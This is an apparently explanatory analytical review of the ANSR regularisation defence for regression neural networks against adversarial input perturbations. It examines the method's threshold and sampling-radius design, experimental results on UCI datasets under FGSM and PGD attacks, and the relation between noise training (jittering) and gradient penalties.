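Nguyen and Raff aim for a network whose local Lipschitz constant stays below a limit K, which can differ between inputs. ANSR uses the difference between the neighbours' targets in place of K, and the sampling radius sets the neighbourhood in which the limit applies. For the two districts, the implied constant is 2 / 0.5 = 4.

The results in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (Banerjee and Sarkar, 2026) support letting the constant vary from place to place. Banerjee and Sarkar fitted networks to 1,000 noisy points from a curve that oscillates quickly at one end and slowly at the other. A single small network smoothed away the fast oscillations. Training a separate network on the five nearest neighbours of each query point cut the median squared error from 0.023 to 0.003. But five neighbours gave a rough fit where the curve was smooth,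 and twenty gave a poor fit where it oscillated, so the best neighbourhood size also varies from place to place.

ANSR estimates K more crudely than *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) estimates similar constants for control problems, because ANSR uses only one pair of points. If the targets are exact and the neighbour is close enough to count as nearby, the ratio for that pair cannot exceed the true function's local constant, but it may be far below it. The 2024 paper instead finds the smallest constants consistent with all the data points within a set distance.

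Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that estimating a constant for every point is hard, particularly in the tail of the data distribution. They also knew of no method that would force a network to be locally Lipschitz. ANSR only encourages this property, so a trained network is not guaranteed to have it.

### Problems with the sampling radius

The weaknesses below are deductions from the formula and the layout of the data sets. Nguyen and Raff did not report them as experimental findings.

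Most importantly, the threshold stays the same when β grows, so ANSR can penalise a network that is exactly right. Suppose the true function is a straight line with slope 4, the targets are exact, and the network has learned the line perfectly. The neighbour is 0.5 away, so the threshold is 2. With β = 2, samples fall up to 1 away, and every sample beyond 0.5 changes the output by more than the threshold. The network's penalty is 4.67, compared with 5.33 under the plain penalty. In general, the perfect network's penalty is a fraction 1 − 1/β³ of the plain penalty. This fraction is 0 at β = 1, seven eighths at β = 2, and 99.8% at β = 8.

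Values above 1 make up 93% of the range that Nguyen and Raff searched. They warn that a large radius in a dense region would "under-regularize" the model, but under their formula a large radius makes the penalty stricter. Their experiments compare ANSR with other defences but not with the plain penalty, so the results do not show how much the threshold contributes.

Close to the training point, the rule is instead too lenient. A sample only 0.1 away can also change the output by 2 without penalty, which is a slope of 20, five times the true slope. Multiplying the threshold by ‖Δ‖/‖x − x′‖ would fix both problems in this example. The penalty would then apply to slopes above 4 at any distance, which is much closer to the Lipschitz condition that motivated it.

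These distances can be much larger than the changes an attack makes. Nguyen and Raff's experiments used an attack radius of 0.1, but ANSR's formula does not include this radius. Banerjee and Sarkar give the standard estimate that the k-th nearest of n data points is about (k/n)^(1/d) away, if the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. By this estimate, the nearest neighbour in Boston Housing, which has 506 rows and 13 features, would be about 0.6 away. Bringing it within 0.1 would take about ten trillion rows.

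Even at β = 0.5, the sampling radius for Boston Housing would then be about 0.3, and fewer than one sample in a million would land inside the L-infinity attack radius. This does little harm if the network is nearly linear over that distance, because the samples still measure its slope and the larger radius acts like a larger λ. But if it is not, the samples provide little information about how the network behaves within an attacker's reach.

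Real data rarely fill the cube, and the exponent then depends on the number of dimensions they occupy. The naval propulsion data are an extreme case. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014) describes 16 measurements from a simulator whose state depends on three quantities: ship speed, compressor decay and turbine decay. With 11,934 rows in three dimensions, the same estimate gives a nearest-neighbour distance of about 0.04, well below the attack radius. ANSR may therefore behave quite differently on different data sets, even with the same β.

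If two training rows have identical inputs, the distance between them is zero, and so is the sampling radius. All 100 samples then coincide with the original, and the penalty is zero however steep the network is at that point. Duplicates are plausible in the Malware data, where 89% of the entries are zero. A defender could avoid this problem by keeping the sampling radius at least as large as the attack radius.

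### Problems with the threshold

When neighbours have equal targets, the threshold is zero, so ANSR penalises every output change at that point, just as the plain penalty does. This can happen even where the true function is steep. In the running example, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ equals 2 at both (1, 1, 1) and (1.2, 1.3, 1), because the effects of changing x₁ and x₂ cancel.

Two of the paper's data sources make such ties likely. In Communities and Crime, the target is the number of murders in a community in 1995. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011) gives the median as 1 and the most common value as 0, so at least half of the 2,215 communities had at most one murder. Even if neighbours were paired at random, at least about one pair in eight would have equal targets, and real neighbours are more alike than random pairs. One community had 1,946 murders.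 Unless its nearest neighbour had a similar number, its threshold is hundreds of murders and the penalty hardly ever applies.

The naval data form a regular grid of 51 levels of compressor decay, 26 of turbine decay and 9 speeds, with one row for each of the 11,934 combinations. Nguyen and Raff predict the two kinds of decay as separate tasks with the same inputs. If a row's nearest neighbour differs from it only by one step of turbine decay, the threshold is 0.001 for the turbine task and zero for the compressor task. A row's threshold for each task therefore depends on which grid direction changes the 16 measurements least.

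Noise in the targets usually has the opposite effect. The difference between two noisy targets includes both errors, so the threshold is on average larger than the true difference. *Optimal Sampling Density for Nonparametric Regression* (2021) uses this to measure noise, because the difference between neighbouring targets approaches the difference between their errors as data become dense. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, half of the thresholds would then be above 0.95σ, even if the true function were flat.

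More data makes this worse. As neighbours move closer together, the sampling radius and the output changes within it shrink, but the noise in the threshold stays the same size. With enough noisy data, almost no sampled change exceeds the threshold and the penalty approaches zero. The implied constant |y − y′|/‖x − x′‖ grows without limit. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) reports the same problem with a related estimate, the largest such ratio over all pairs of data points. It discusses subtracting twice the largest possible error from each output difference as one remedy, but the size of that error is generally unknown.

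Another remedy is to use several neighbours, which in many dimensions are not much further away than the nearest one. By Banerjee and Sarkar's formula, the tenth neighbour in 13 dimensions is only about 19% further away than the first. Combining them is harder. Taking the largest difference would prevent most accidental ties but increase the effect of noise. Averaging the neighbours' targets would reduce the noise, but neighbours on opposite sides of x would cancel out the slope that the threshold is supposed to capture.

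The indicator causes a separate problem, because the penalty jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of 2, the penalty rises from 0 to 4.04 when the output change grows from 1.99 to 2.01. *Sparse Signal Estimation by Maximally Sparse Convex Optimization* (2013) describes the same sensitivity in signal processing, where "hard" thresholding sets small values to zero and leaves large ones unchanged.

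Averaging over many samples smooths the jump in the penalty's value but does not correct the gradient used in training. Backpropagation treats the indicator as a constant, so it misses the effect of samples crossing the threshold as the weights change. For a one-feature linear network with slope 2.5, a sampling radius of 1 and a threshold of 2, the expected penalty rises by 2.09 per unit of slope, but backpropagation gives 0.81 on average. Training therefore pushes too weakly against output changes just above the threshold, and does not quite minimise the loss as written.

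A soft threshold, which subtracts the threshold from every larger value, removes the jump. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) notes that soft thresholding has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never amplifies a small change in its input. In ANSR, the penalty on each sample would become the square of the excess over the threshold. For the two districts, the excesses are 0.5 and 1, and the penalty falls from 3.81 to 0.31, so λ would need retuning. This version fits Nguyen and Raff's stated aim better, because the part of each change that they consider reasonable would never be penalised.

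## How well did ANSR hold up against gradient attacks?

Nguyen and Raff tested ANSR on six regression tasks. Under PGD attacks, it had a lower average error than an undefended network on all six, and a lower error than either rival defence on five. The protection is clear for house prices and CT scans, but too small to measure for turbine decay. On the crime data, most of the improvement comes from better accuracy on unaltered inputs.

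### The experiment

The six tasks come from five data sets in the UCI repository, one of which supplies both naval tasks.

| Task | Rows | Features | Number to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 506 | 13 | Median house value in a district, in thousands of dollars |
| Communities and Crime | 2,215 | 101 | Murders in a community in 1995 |
| CT Slices | 53,500 | 384 | Position of a scan slice along the body |
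| Malware | 107,856 | 482 | Risk score of a program, from 0 to 1 |
| Naval compressor | 11,934 | 16 | Compressor decay coefficient |
| Naval turbine | 11,934 | 16 | Turbine decay coefficient |

Each network had a single hidden layer of 13 to 482 rectified linear units (ReLUs), depending on the task. ReLUs leave positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. On Malware, a sigmoid function kept the output between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Raff trained every network six times from different random starting weights and reported the mean and standard deviation of its mean squared error on the test set.

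The attacker knew the network, its weights and the training data. FGSM and PGD both used an L-infinity radius of 0.1 on the normalised features, and PGD started from the unaltered input.

ANSR had two rivals besides the undefended network. The first was the pseudo-Huber loss, which replaces the squared error during training. For a residual a it is

δ² (√(1 + (a/δ)²) − 1)

This loss behaves like a²/2 when the residual is small and like δ|a| when it is large. Its derivative determines how strongly each training point affects the network's output during training. With δ = 1, the derivative is 0.71 for a residual of 1 and 1 for a residual of 1,000, compared with 2 and 2,000 under squared error. A few extreme training points therefore can't dominate the fit. Nguyen and Raff reasoned that a network that ignores outliers learns a simpler function, which might give attackers less to exploit.

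The second rival was the loss-gradient penalty. They used the L1 norm without squaring it, so the training loss was

(f(x) − y)² + 2σ |f(x) − y| ‖∇f(x)‖₁

If the weight σ equals the attack radius, this is the first-order estimate of the squared error after an L-infinity attack. A fourth network combined all three defences.

Nguyen and Raff chose each defence's settings by random search, picking those that gave the lowest error under PGD. Each defence was therefore tuned against the same attack, at the same radius, that was later used to test it. This favours all the defences, including ANSR, whose two settings could be adjusted to suit the radius.

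The σ for the loss-gradient penalty is usually 0.1, but the paper drew it uniformly from 0.01 to 16 to make the baseline stronger. Only about one draw in 180 would be 0.1 or less, and 94% would be above 1. The paper doesn't give the number of draws, but unless it was large, the search probably included no values near 0.1. Sampling on a logarithmic scale would have covered both small and large values.

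### Error before and after the attack

The table gives mean squared error on clean inputs, then under PGD. The two naval rows are in units of 0.0001.

| Task | No defence | Pseudo-Huber | Loss-gradient penalty | ANSR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 14.7 → 48.9 | 14.4 → 43.6 | 13.2 → 37.3 | 14.8 → 25.0 | 16.3 → 25.2 |
| Crime | 1,840 → 2,010 | 295 → 354 | 1,760 → 1,910 | 252 → 287 | 315 → 348 |
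| CT Slices | 94 → 522 | 96 → 545 | 102 → 376 | 145 → 321 | 130 → 270 |
| Malware | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.066 → 0.287 | 0.072 → 0.157 | 0.062 → 0.251 | 0.181 → 0.194 |
| Compressor | 3.4 → 173 | 3.5 → 144 | 3.6 → 142 | 3.1 → 118 | 3.2 → 122 |
| Turbine | 1.4 → 132 | 1.3 → 154 | 1.5 → 133 | 1.6 → 127 | 2.0 → 119 |

A defence can lower the attacked error by making the network harder to attack or simply by making it more accurate. Subtracting the clean error from the PGD error gives the rise that the attack caused:

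| Task | No defence | Pseudo-Huber | Loss-gradient penalty | ANSR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 34.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Crime | 170 | 59 | 150 | 35 | 33 |
| CT Slices | 428 | 449 | 274 | 176 | 140 |
| Malware | 0.255 | 0.221 | 0.085 | 0.189 | 0.013 |
| Compressor | 170 | 140 | 138 | 115 | 119 |
| Turbine | 131 | 153 | 131 | 125 | 117 |

ANSR's best result was on Boston, where it cut the rise in mean squared error by 70% and left the error on clean inputs unchanged. The undefended network's root mean squared error went from about $3,800 to $7,000 under attack, while ANSR's went from about $3,800 to $5,000. Under PGD, the gap in mean squared error between ANSR and the loss-gradient penalty was 12.3. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 2.0 for either method, so random starting weights can't explain the gap. However, the loss-gradient network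 was slightly more accurate on clean inputs, and would have the lower overall error if fewer than about 12% of inputs were attacked.

On CT Slices, ANSR cut the rise in error under attack by 59% but raised the clean error by more than half. *Relative location of CT slices on axial axis* (Graf, Kriegel and colleagues, 2011) defines the target on a scale from 0 at the top of the head to 180 at the soles of the feet. ANSR's typical clean error on that scale was 12.0, against 9.7 without a defence. Judged by mean squared error, a hospital that expected attacks on fewer than 20% of its scans would do better with the undefended network. ANSR does better than the loss-gradient penalty only if attackers alter more than about 44% of the inputs. ANSR's clean error also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 44, compared with 6 for the undefended network.

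The 53,500 CT slices come from only 74 patients, an average of 723 each, so a slice's nearest neighbour is probably often another slice from the same scan. Nguyen and Raff don't report whether they kept each patient's slices together when they split the data. If they split slice by slice, the test measured how well the networks handle patients already in the training data.

On Malware the loss-gradient penalty did best, cutting the rise in error by two thirds, compared with a quarter for ANSR. The search had chosen σ = 2.9, 29 times the attack radius, and Nguyen and Raff attribute the penalty's success to this freedom to over-regularise. PGD did less damage to this network than the weaker FGSM, which is a reason to doubt that PGD found its worst case. ANSR's squared error under attack was 0.251, slightly worse than a program that always answered 0.5, whose squared error could never exceed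 0.25 because the target lies between 0 and 1.

Combining ANSR with the other two defences gave the smallest rise in error under attack on five of the six tasks, but a higher clean error than ANSR alone on five. On Malware, the combination's clean error was nearly three times that of the undefended network, with a mean of 0.181 and a standard deviation of 0.129. Some of its six networks must have been far less accurate than others, perhaps because their outputs had become nearly constant. CT Slices is the only task where the combination had both a lower clean error and a lower attacked error than ANSR alone. Nguyen and Raff take the combined results as a sign that ANSR does something different from the other two defences.

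### The crime data

The largest improvement in the paper is on Crime, where ANSR reduced the error under PGD by a factor of seven, from 2,010 to 287. But the undefended network's error was already 1,840 on clean inputs. Lower clean error accounts for 1,588 of the 1,723 improvement, or 92%.

The rise in error also fell, from 170 to 35, but the better clean fit explains part of this drop too. An attack that moves a prediction further from the true value by d adds 2|r|d + d² to the squared error, where r is the clean residual. Moving a prediction by one murder adds 3 if the residual was 1, and 81 if it was 40. A more accurate network therefore shows a smaller rise even when its predictions move just as far.

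Pseudo-Huber, which doesn't penalise sensitivity, achieved 96% of ANSR's improvement under PGD. This suggests that outliers were the main problem, which is also Nguyen and Raff's interpretation. The outliers are extreme. In figures from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the mean number of murders is 7.8 and the standard deviation is 58, and one community with 1,946 murders accounts for half of the variance in the data set. If the test set contained a fifth of the communities, a single prediction that was wrong by 900 murders would add about 1,830 to the mean squared error, which is close to the undefended network's entire error on clean data.

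A handful of large cities could therefore determine the Crime result. Nguyen and Raff report a target range of 0 to 1,000, so the most extreme community may not have been in their test set, or they may have removed it. Retraining six times doesn't show whether a few cities determined the result, because it changes the starting weights but, as far as the paper describes, not the training/test split.

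The attack is also unrealistic on these data. The population feature has a standard deviation of about 204,600, according to the same UCI Machine Learning Repository figures. If normalising meant dividing by the standard deviation, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker add or remove about 20,500 people. That is enough to remove nine tenths of the median community's 22,792 people and to give the smallest communities a negative population. If normalising instead meant scaling by the range, the radius corresponds to about 730,000 people. The experiment assumes that the number of murders stays the same after such a change, which is unlikely in either case.

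### The naval data

On Turbine, ANSR lowered the PGD error from 0.0132 to 0.0127. The standard deviations are 0.0027 and 0.0045, so the difference is well within the variation between runs. The "best on five out of six" result therefore includes one task where ANSR had no demonstrable effect. On Compressor, the error fell further, from 0.0173 to 0.0118, but ANSR's lead over the loss-gradient penalty (0.0142) is about one standard deviation.

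A more basic problem affects both tasks. The targets are spread evenly from 0.95 to 1 for the compressor and from 0.975 to 1 for the turbine, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Always predicting the middle of the range gives a mean squared error of 0.00022 for the compressor and 0.00006 for the turbine. Every network in the experiment did worse than that, even on clean inputs:

| Task | Constant prediction, clean or attacked | Lowest clean error of any network | ANSR under PGD |
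|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor | 0.00022 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Turbine | 0.00006 | 0.00013 | 0.0127 |

An attacker can't change the output of a model that always predicts the same value, so the model's error stays the same under attack. On Compressor, ANSR's error under attack is about 54 times as high as this constant model's error.

This comparison assumes that the targets kept their original scale. Nguyen and Raff mention normalising only the inputs, and their Boston errors are clearly in the original units. If they rescaled the naval targets, the networks were very accurate and the comparison with a constant no longer applies.

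Under the same assumption, simply clipping predictions to the known output range would have beaten every defence. The compressor coefficient can only vary within a range 0.05 wide, so no attack could then cause a squared error above 0.0025, about a fifth of ANSR's average. For the turbine coefficient, the limit would be 0.000625. Anyone who deploys a regression network with a known output range should probably clip its predictions first, however they train it.

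### Why did ANSR work?

Nguyen and Raff credit ANSR's results to greater numerical stability, and its lead over the loss-gradient penalty to the threshold.

The paper's most direct evidence for the role of stability is a set of histograms of how much PGD changed individual predictions. Without a defence, the shape varied by task, with one peak on Crime, two on Boston and Malware, and an irregular pattern on CT Slices. The two rival defences mostly shifted the distribution towards smaller values without changing its shape much. ANSR reduced the largest values and, on every task except Turbine, concentrated most values at the low end, with a tail to the right. On every task except Malware, most values were near zero. The histograms show that ANSR protected most inputs and not just a few very bad ones, which an average couldn't show.

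It is less clear what the histograms measure. The caption describes the attack's effect on the network's response, which suggests they measure output deviation. But in the text, Nguyen and Raff define the magnitude as the distance between the attacked prediction and the true value, which includes the clean error. Under that definition, greater accuracy would shift a network's histogram to the left even if the network were no more stable, as probably happened on Crime.

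The stability hypothesis is also hard to test in this form. By their definition, being stable is nearly the same as being hard to attack, so finding that robust networks are stable adds little. A more informative test would compare the networks' output gradients, or their response to random changes, and check whether these predict which networks and inputs resist PGD. Liu and colleagues did part of this check for their image-quality networks by measuring gradients on test images. The ANSR paper reports no such measurement.

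Nguyen and Raff instead tried to rule out other explanations.

There is good evidence that ANSR does more than a robust loss on Boston and CT Slices. If ANSR only limited the influence of outliers, pseudo-Huber should do as well or better, and the two should succeed on the same tasks. But pseudo-Huber cut the rise by only 15% on Boston and made it slightly larger on CT Slices, and its PGD error was higher than ANSR's on all six tasks. The two performed similarly on Crime and Malware, and on Crime the robust-loss explanation is still the simplest.

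Attacks showed some tendency to do more damage where the true value was larger, but there were many exceptions. With ANSR or pseudo-Huber on Crime, the damage did not depend on the number of murders across two orders of magnitude. On CT Slices, all the networks were sharply more vulnerable for slices at around 27 on the 180-point scale, roughly 15% of the way down the body. Nobody has explained this spike, and it is worth investigating because it appeared whichever defence was used.

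Nguyen and Raff examined whether a network is easier to attack where it has few training examples nearby. Their plots showed no consistent relation between the damage and the distance to the nearest neighbour. On the naval data, the most damaging attacks all occurred in dense regions. They count this as evidence against the hypothesis, but most points lie in dense regions, so the most damaging attacks would tend to occur there even if density had no effect.

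Ruling out these explanations does not prove that numerical instability is the cause, and Nguyen and Raff call it only the "best current explanation".

### Did the threshold help?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of ANSR's threshold, because Nguyen and Raff did not include the plain sampled penalty among the rivals.

ANSR outperformed the loss-gradient penalty, which penalises even small changes, and they infer from this that the threshold helps. But the two defences differ in several other ways. ANSR squares each output change, samples inputs at some distance from the training point, and has two settings to tune. Most importantly, ANSR penalises changes in the prediction, while the loss-gradient penalty penalises changes in the loss and has no effect where the network fits a training point exactly.

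That last difference could account for much of the gap. The loss-gradient penalty covers the 2|r|d part of the damage but misses d², the squared output deviation, which was by far the larger part on the naval tasks. The root mean squared error of the undefended compressor network rose from 0.018 to 0.132. An attack can't raise this error by more than the root-mean-square output deviation, so that deviation was at least 0.113, and its square makes up at least three quarters of the rise in mean squared error. The same calculation for the turbine gives about four fifths. The loss-gradient penalty reduced the rise in error by only 18% on Compressor and not at all on Turbine, as one would expect if it was acting on the wrong quantity. An output-gradient penalty would have been a fairer comparison, since it also permits no free changes but doesn't have this flaw.

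Knowing the settings that the search chose for ANSR would also help, because the threshold matters less as β grows. With β at 4.25, the middle of its range, a network that had learned a straight line perfectly would have incurred 98.7% of the plain penalty. Nguyen and Raff report only one setting, the loss-gradient weight on Malware.

The Malware result is some evidence against the idea that a regression network needs unpenalised changes, since the penalty that allows none did best there. They attribute that success to over-regularising, which the threshold was meant to prevent. The threshold may well help on CT Slices or Boston, but the plain penalty might have performed just as well there, or better.

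### Missing opponents

Adversarial training was already the standard defence for classifiers in 2018. Nguyen and Raff cite Mądry and colleagues' work for its attack but do not test its defence. Computation can't have been the obstacle, since training on ten-step PGD inputs needs about eleven forward and backward passes per training point, while ANSR needs 101 predictions. The omission matters because they base their claim that ANSR outperforms earlier approaches on a comparison with only two.

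Results from other regression tasks vary too much to predict how adversarial training would have done on house prices with 13 hidden units. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) found that adversarial training made a convolutional network much more robust but made little difference to an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step. The two networks had different forecasting tasks, so either the task or the architecture could explain the different results.

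Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights and takes almost no extra computation, is also missing. Testing it would have been especially informative on Crime, where the undefended network's problem was that it fit clean data poorly.

The attacks were probably adequate on most tasks. FGSM and PGD gave almost the same error: 48.3 and 48.9 on undefended Boston, 516 and 522 on CT Slices. A single FGSM step is already the worst case for a linear function, so this agreement suggests that these small networks were nearly linear within the attack radius. Malware is the exception, with errors of 0.278 under FGSM and 0.322 under PGD when undefended, and its sigmoid output makes the function more curved. Near-linearity gives more confidence in the attacks, but it also limits how far the results generalise, because ANSR's more distant samples would be less informative about a deep network that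 bends sharply.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No later study appears to have independently replicated ANSR or compared it directly with other defences. The original is a workshop paper, and research on regression attacks has remained a small field. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) evaluated more than 200 models and seven ways of making them robust to attacks on tabular data, but only for classification.

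Later regression work has adopted the idea of stability more than ANSR's method. Yu and colleagues cite Nguyen and Raff's stability argument to support their own training loss, which replaces the squared error with a measure of how far the distribution of predictions is from that of the true values. The measure compares pairs of training points and encourages the network to give similar predictions for similar inputs. Like ANSR, it uses the other training data to determine how the output should vary. Yu and colleagues tested their method with FGSM and PGD on six regression data sets, but they compared it with five other methods based on the information bottleneck, a principle for discarding input details that don't help the prediction, rather than with ANSR.

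Among later experiments, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) has the setup most similar to Nguyen and Raff's in 2018. It uses PGD to attack networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained on data from the UCI repository. Its penalty acts on a global Lipschitz constant, whereas Nguyen and Raff had rejected a global limit in favour of a local one. The 2026 method adjusts a trained network by solving a convex problem, in which any local minimum is also the best solution overall, and the adjusted networks resisted PGD better.

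## Does stability under random noise give stability under attack?

ANSR trains a network on random input changes, but an attacker chooses the change. Training on random changes can still protect against attacks, because both kinds of change affect the prediction through the same gradient. This works best against L2 attacks on nearly linear networks. Stability under random noise is a much poorer guide to stability under L-infinity attacks that alter hundreds of inputs at once.

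### The typical change and the worst change

For a linear function and random changes drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball of radius r, the plain sampled penalty is r²/3 times the squared L2 norm of the gradient. A Taylor expansion extends this to curved functions when r is small, because f(x + Δ) − f(x) is then close to ∇f(x)·Δ:

E[(f(x + Δ) − f(x))²] ≈ (r²/3) ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

The remaining terms are of order r⁴, because odd powers of the changes average to zero.

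The typical (root-mean-square) random shift is r/√3 times the L2 norm of the gradient, while the worst shift is r times its L1 norm. The ratio of the worst shift to the typical one depends on how the gradient is spread over the features, ranging from √3 if only one feature matters to √(3D) if all D features matter equally. The table uses a radius of 0.1.

| Gradient | Typical random shift | Worst shift | Ratio |
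|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, (3, −2, 1) | 0.22 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| One entry of 0.05, the rest zero | 0.0029 | 0.005 | 1.7 |
| 13 entries of 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 6.2 |
| 384 entries of 0.05 | 0.057 | 1.92 | 34 |

Drawing more samples doesn't bring the sampled shifts close to the worst one. With 384 equal entries, fewer than one draw in 10²⁰ would produce even half of the worst shift, whereas ANSR takes 100 draws per training point at each step. Keeping only the largest of those 100 shifts would help little, because it is usually less than three times the typical shift.

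However, a penalty can limit the effect of the worst input change without finding that change. For L2 attacks, if the changes are drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius ε, the mean squared shift in the output is ε²‖∇f(x)‖₂²/(D + 2), and the worst squared shift is ε²‖∇f(x)‖₂². The worst is D + 2 times the mean for any nonzero gradient, so multiplying λ by 15 for Boston Housing, or by 386 for CT Slices, would turn a penalty on the mean into a penalty on the worst case.

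No such correction exists for L-infinity attacks, because the average then measures a different norm from the one that determines the attack's effect. For example, a network that reports a temperature from 100 sensors, all showing the same value, can read one sensor with a weight of 1 or average all 100 with a weight of 0.01 each. Averaging cuts the typical shift under independent random noise by a factor of ten, so the sampled penalty is much lower. But an attacker who can raise every sensor reading by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.1 in both cases.

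The sampled penalty still gives some protection because the L1 norm can never exceed √D times the L2 norm. Reducing the L2 norm enough therefore limits the damage from an L-infinity attack, though it may flatten the network more than is needed to resist the attack. The number of inputs alone doesn't determine how well sampling works. In Nguyen and Raff's experiments, ANSR gave more protection on CT Slices, which has 384 inputs, than on the two naval tasks, which have 16.

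All of this assumes that the network is nearly linear within the radius. Suppose a single ReLU adds max(0, s − 10) to a prediction, where s is the sum of the changes to 384 features. Under random changes of up to 0.1 per feature, s has a standard deviation of 1.13, so it practically never reaches 10. The sampled penalty and the gradient penalty on this ReLU are therefore effectively zero, and no choice of λ would fix this. But an attacker who raises every feature by 0.1 makes s equal to 38.4 and shifts the prediction by 28.4.

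Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, found that changes chosen by an attacker caused large errors far more often than random ones. They attacked neural operators, networks that predict a whole physical field, in this case the pressure and flow at 3,977 points in a heat exchanger. An evolutionary search that altered three of the 102 inputs, within physical limits, pushed one network's error above 30% on 94.5% of test cases. Random changes of the same size almost never did. Testing a regression network with random noise can therefore make it look far safer than it is. None of these networks had been trained with noise, so the result doesn't show whether such training would have helped.

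### Jittering

Jittering adds random noise to the training inputs and keeps their true target values. It resembles a sampled stability penalty (also called a consistency penalty), but the two compare the noisy prediction with different things. Jittering compares it with the true value y, and the sampled penalty compares it with the clean prediction f(x). Expanding the square shows how they are related:

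E[(f(x + Δ) − y)²] = (f(x) − y)² + E[(f(x + Δ) − f(x))²] + 2(f(x) − y) E[f(x + Δ) − f(x)]

The first two terms on the right are the squared error and the sampled penalty with λ = 1. For a linear function the last term is zero, so jittering is the same as the sampled penalty. In the running example, jittering with a radius of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.297.

For a curved function, the last term is approximately the noise variance times the residual times the sum of the second derivatives. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that this term can be negative, in which case jittering encourages curvature. For example, if f(x) = x² at x = 0, with a true value of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise lowers the loss from 1 to 0.980 because it moves the average prediction towards the true value. Doubling the curvature, to 2x²,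 lowers the loss further, to 0.961, but raises the sampled penalty from 0.0003 to 0.0012.

The standard reference for the link between noise and gradient penalties is Bishop (1995), *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. (Tikhonov regularisation penalises the size of a function's derivatives.) Bishop argues that the curvature term disappears once training has finished, because the best network then predicts almost exactly the average target at each input. Positive and negative residuals therefore cancel, even if individual residuals are large. The remaining loss is the squared error plus the noise variance times the squared L2 norm of the output gradient.

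The equivalence is exact for linear functions, but for curved ones it holds only up to a constant factor. The curvature term is nearly zero at the minimum, but its slope isn't, and the slope affects where the minimum lies. The discrepancy follows from an observation in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) that training with noisy inputs in effect fits a blurred target, the true function averaged over the noise. Suppose the true function is a sine wave of period 1, the inputs are evenly spread and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Blurring shrinks the wave by 4.8%. The gradient penalty that Bishop's argument gives for this noise shrinks it by 9.0%, nearly twice as much, and the ratio approaches two as the noise gets smaller.

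In practice this matters little, because people tune the strength of either method by trial. In Rifai and colleagues' comparison on handwritten digits, jittering cut a network's test error on MNIST from 1.82% to 1.33%, and a gradient penalty cut it to 1.31%. On a second set, USPS, both cut it from 5.74% to 4.85%. These are classifiers' errors on clean inputs, so they support the equivalence but don't measure stability under attack. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, derive a related equivalence for networks whose first layer is random and fixed. With enough noisy copies of the data, Gaussian jittering is equivalent to a weighted penalty on the squared weights of the trained layer.

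A defender may still prefer a sampled penalty to jittering, because the penalty can combine very small noise with a large λ. Jittering has only one setting, the noise level, so strengthening it means sampling further from the data, where blurring is worse and the network may no longer be nearly linear. But a penalty sampled with small noise measures little more than the gradient at the training point, and Rifai and colleagues warn that a small gradient there guarantees stability only for infinitesimal changes.

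### A model in which noise is enough

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, prove that jittering can produce the best possible defence in one simple setting. They study inverse problems, a form of regression with many outputs. The input is a corrupted or indirect measurement, and the true value is the clean signal that the network tries to reconstruct from it. The attacker can change the measurement by an L2 distance of at most ε.

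The theorem concerns denoising, where the measurement is the signal plus Gaussian noise. The signals all lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of measurements. Let S² be the mean squared length of the signal and N² the mean squared length of the part of the noise that lies inside the subspace. The denoiser is linear and symmetric. As d grows, the one with the lowest expected worst-case squared error does two things: it discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by

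α = (S² − εSN / √(S² + N² − ε²)) / (S² + N²)

This holds when the attack is smaller than the signal (ε < S). A stronger attack could cancel the signal completely, and the best denoiser then always outputs zero.

Ordinary training on jittered measurements produces a denoiser of the same form. Write J² for the mean squared length of the added noise inside the subspace. The multiplier is then

α = S² / (S² + N² + J²)

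More jitter means a smaller multiplier, so for every ε below S some noise level gives exactly the robust one. Setting the two expressions equal gives

J² = (ε²N² + εSN √(S² + N² − ε²)) / (S² − ε²)

Take S = 1, N = 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.3:

| Denoiser | Multiplier | Clean squared error | Attacked squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.472 |
| Jittering with J² = 0.202, or the best robust denoiser | 0.689 | 0.216 | 0.450 |

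The jitter has to be much larger than the attack. Its mean squared length inside the subspace is 0.202, compared with 0.09 for the attack. Jitter also spreads over all n dimensions, so if the subspace has a tenth of them, the full noise vector has a typical length of about 1.4, which is longer than the signal. In this example, even the best linear denoiser reduces the attacked error by only 5%, because ordinary training on noisy measurements already produces a fairly stable denoiser.

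Averaging over random noise gives the worst-case optimum here because the attack uses the L2 norm and the denoiser is linear and equally sensitive in every direction inside the subspace. Its average sensitivity therefore determines its worst sensitivity, although the two can differ greatly in general. In most other inverse problems, sensitivity varies with direction. A blurred photograph, for example, preserves broad shapes well and fine detail badly, so reconstructing it requires amplifying some directions more than others. For such problems, Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for the best robust linear method and support it with simulations. Jittering doesn't generally match that method, although the gap in their simulations was small.

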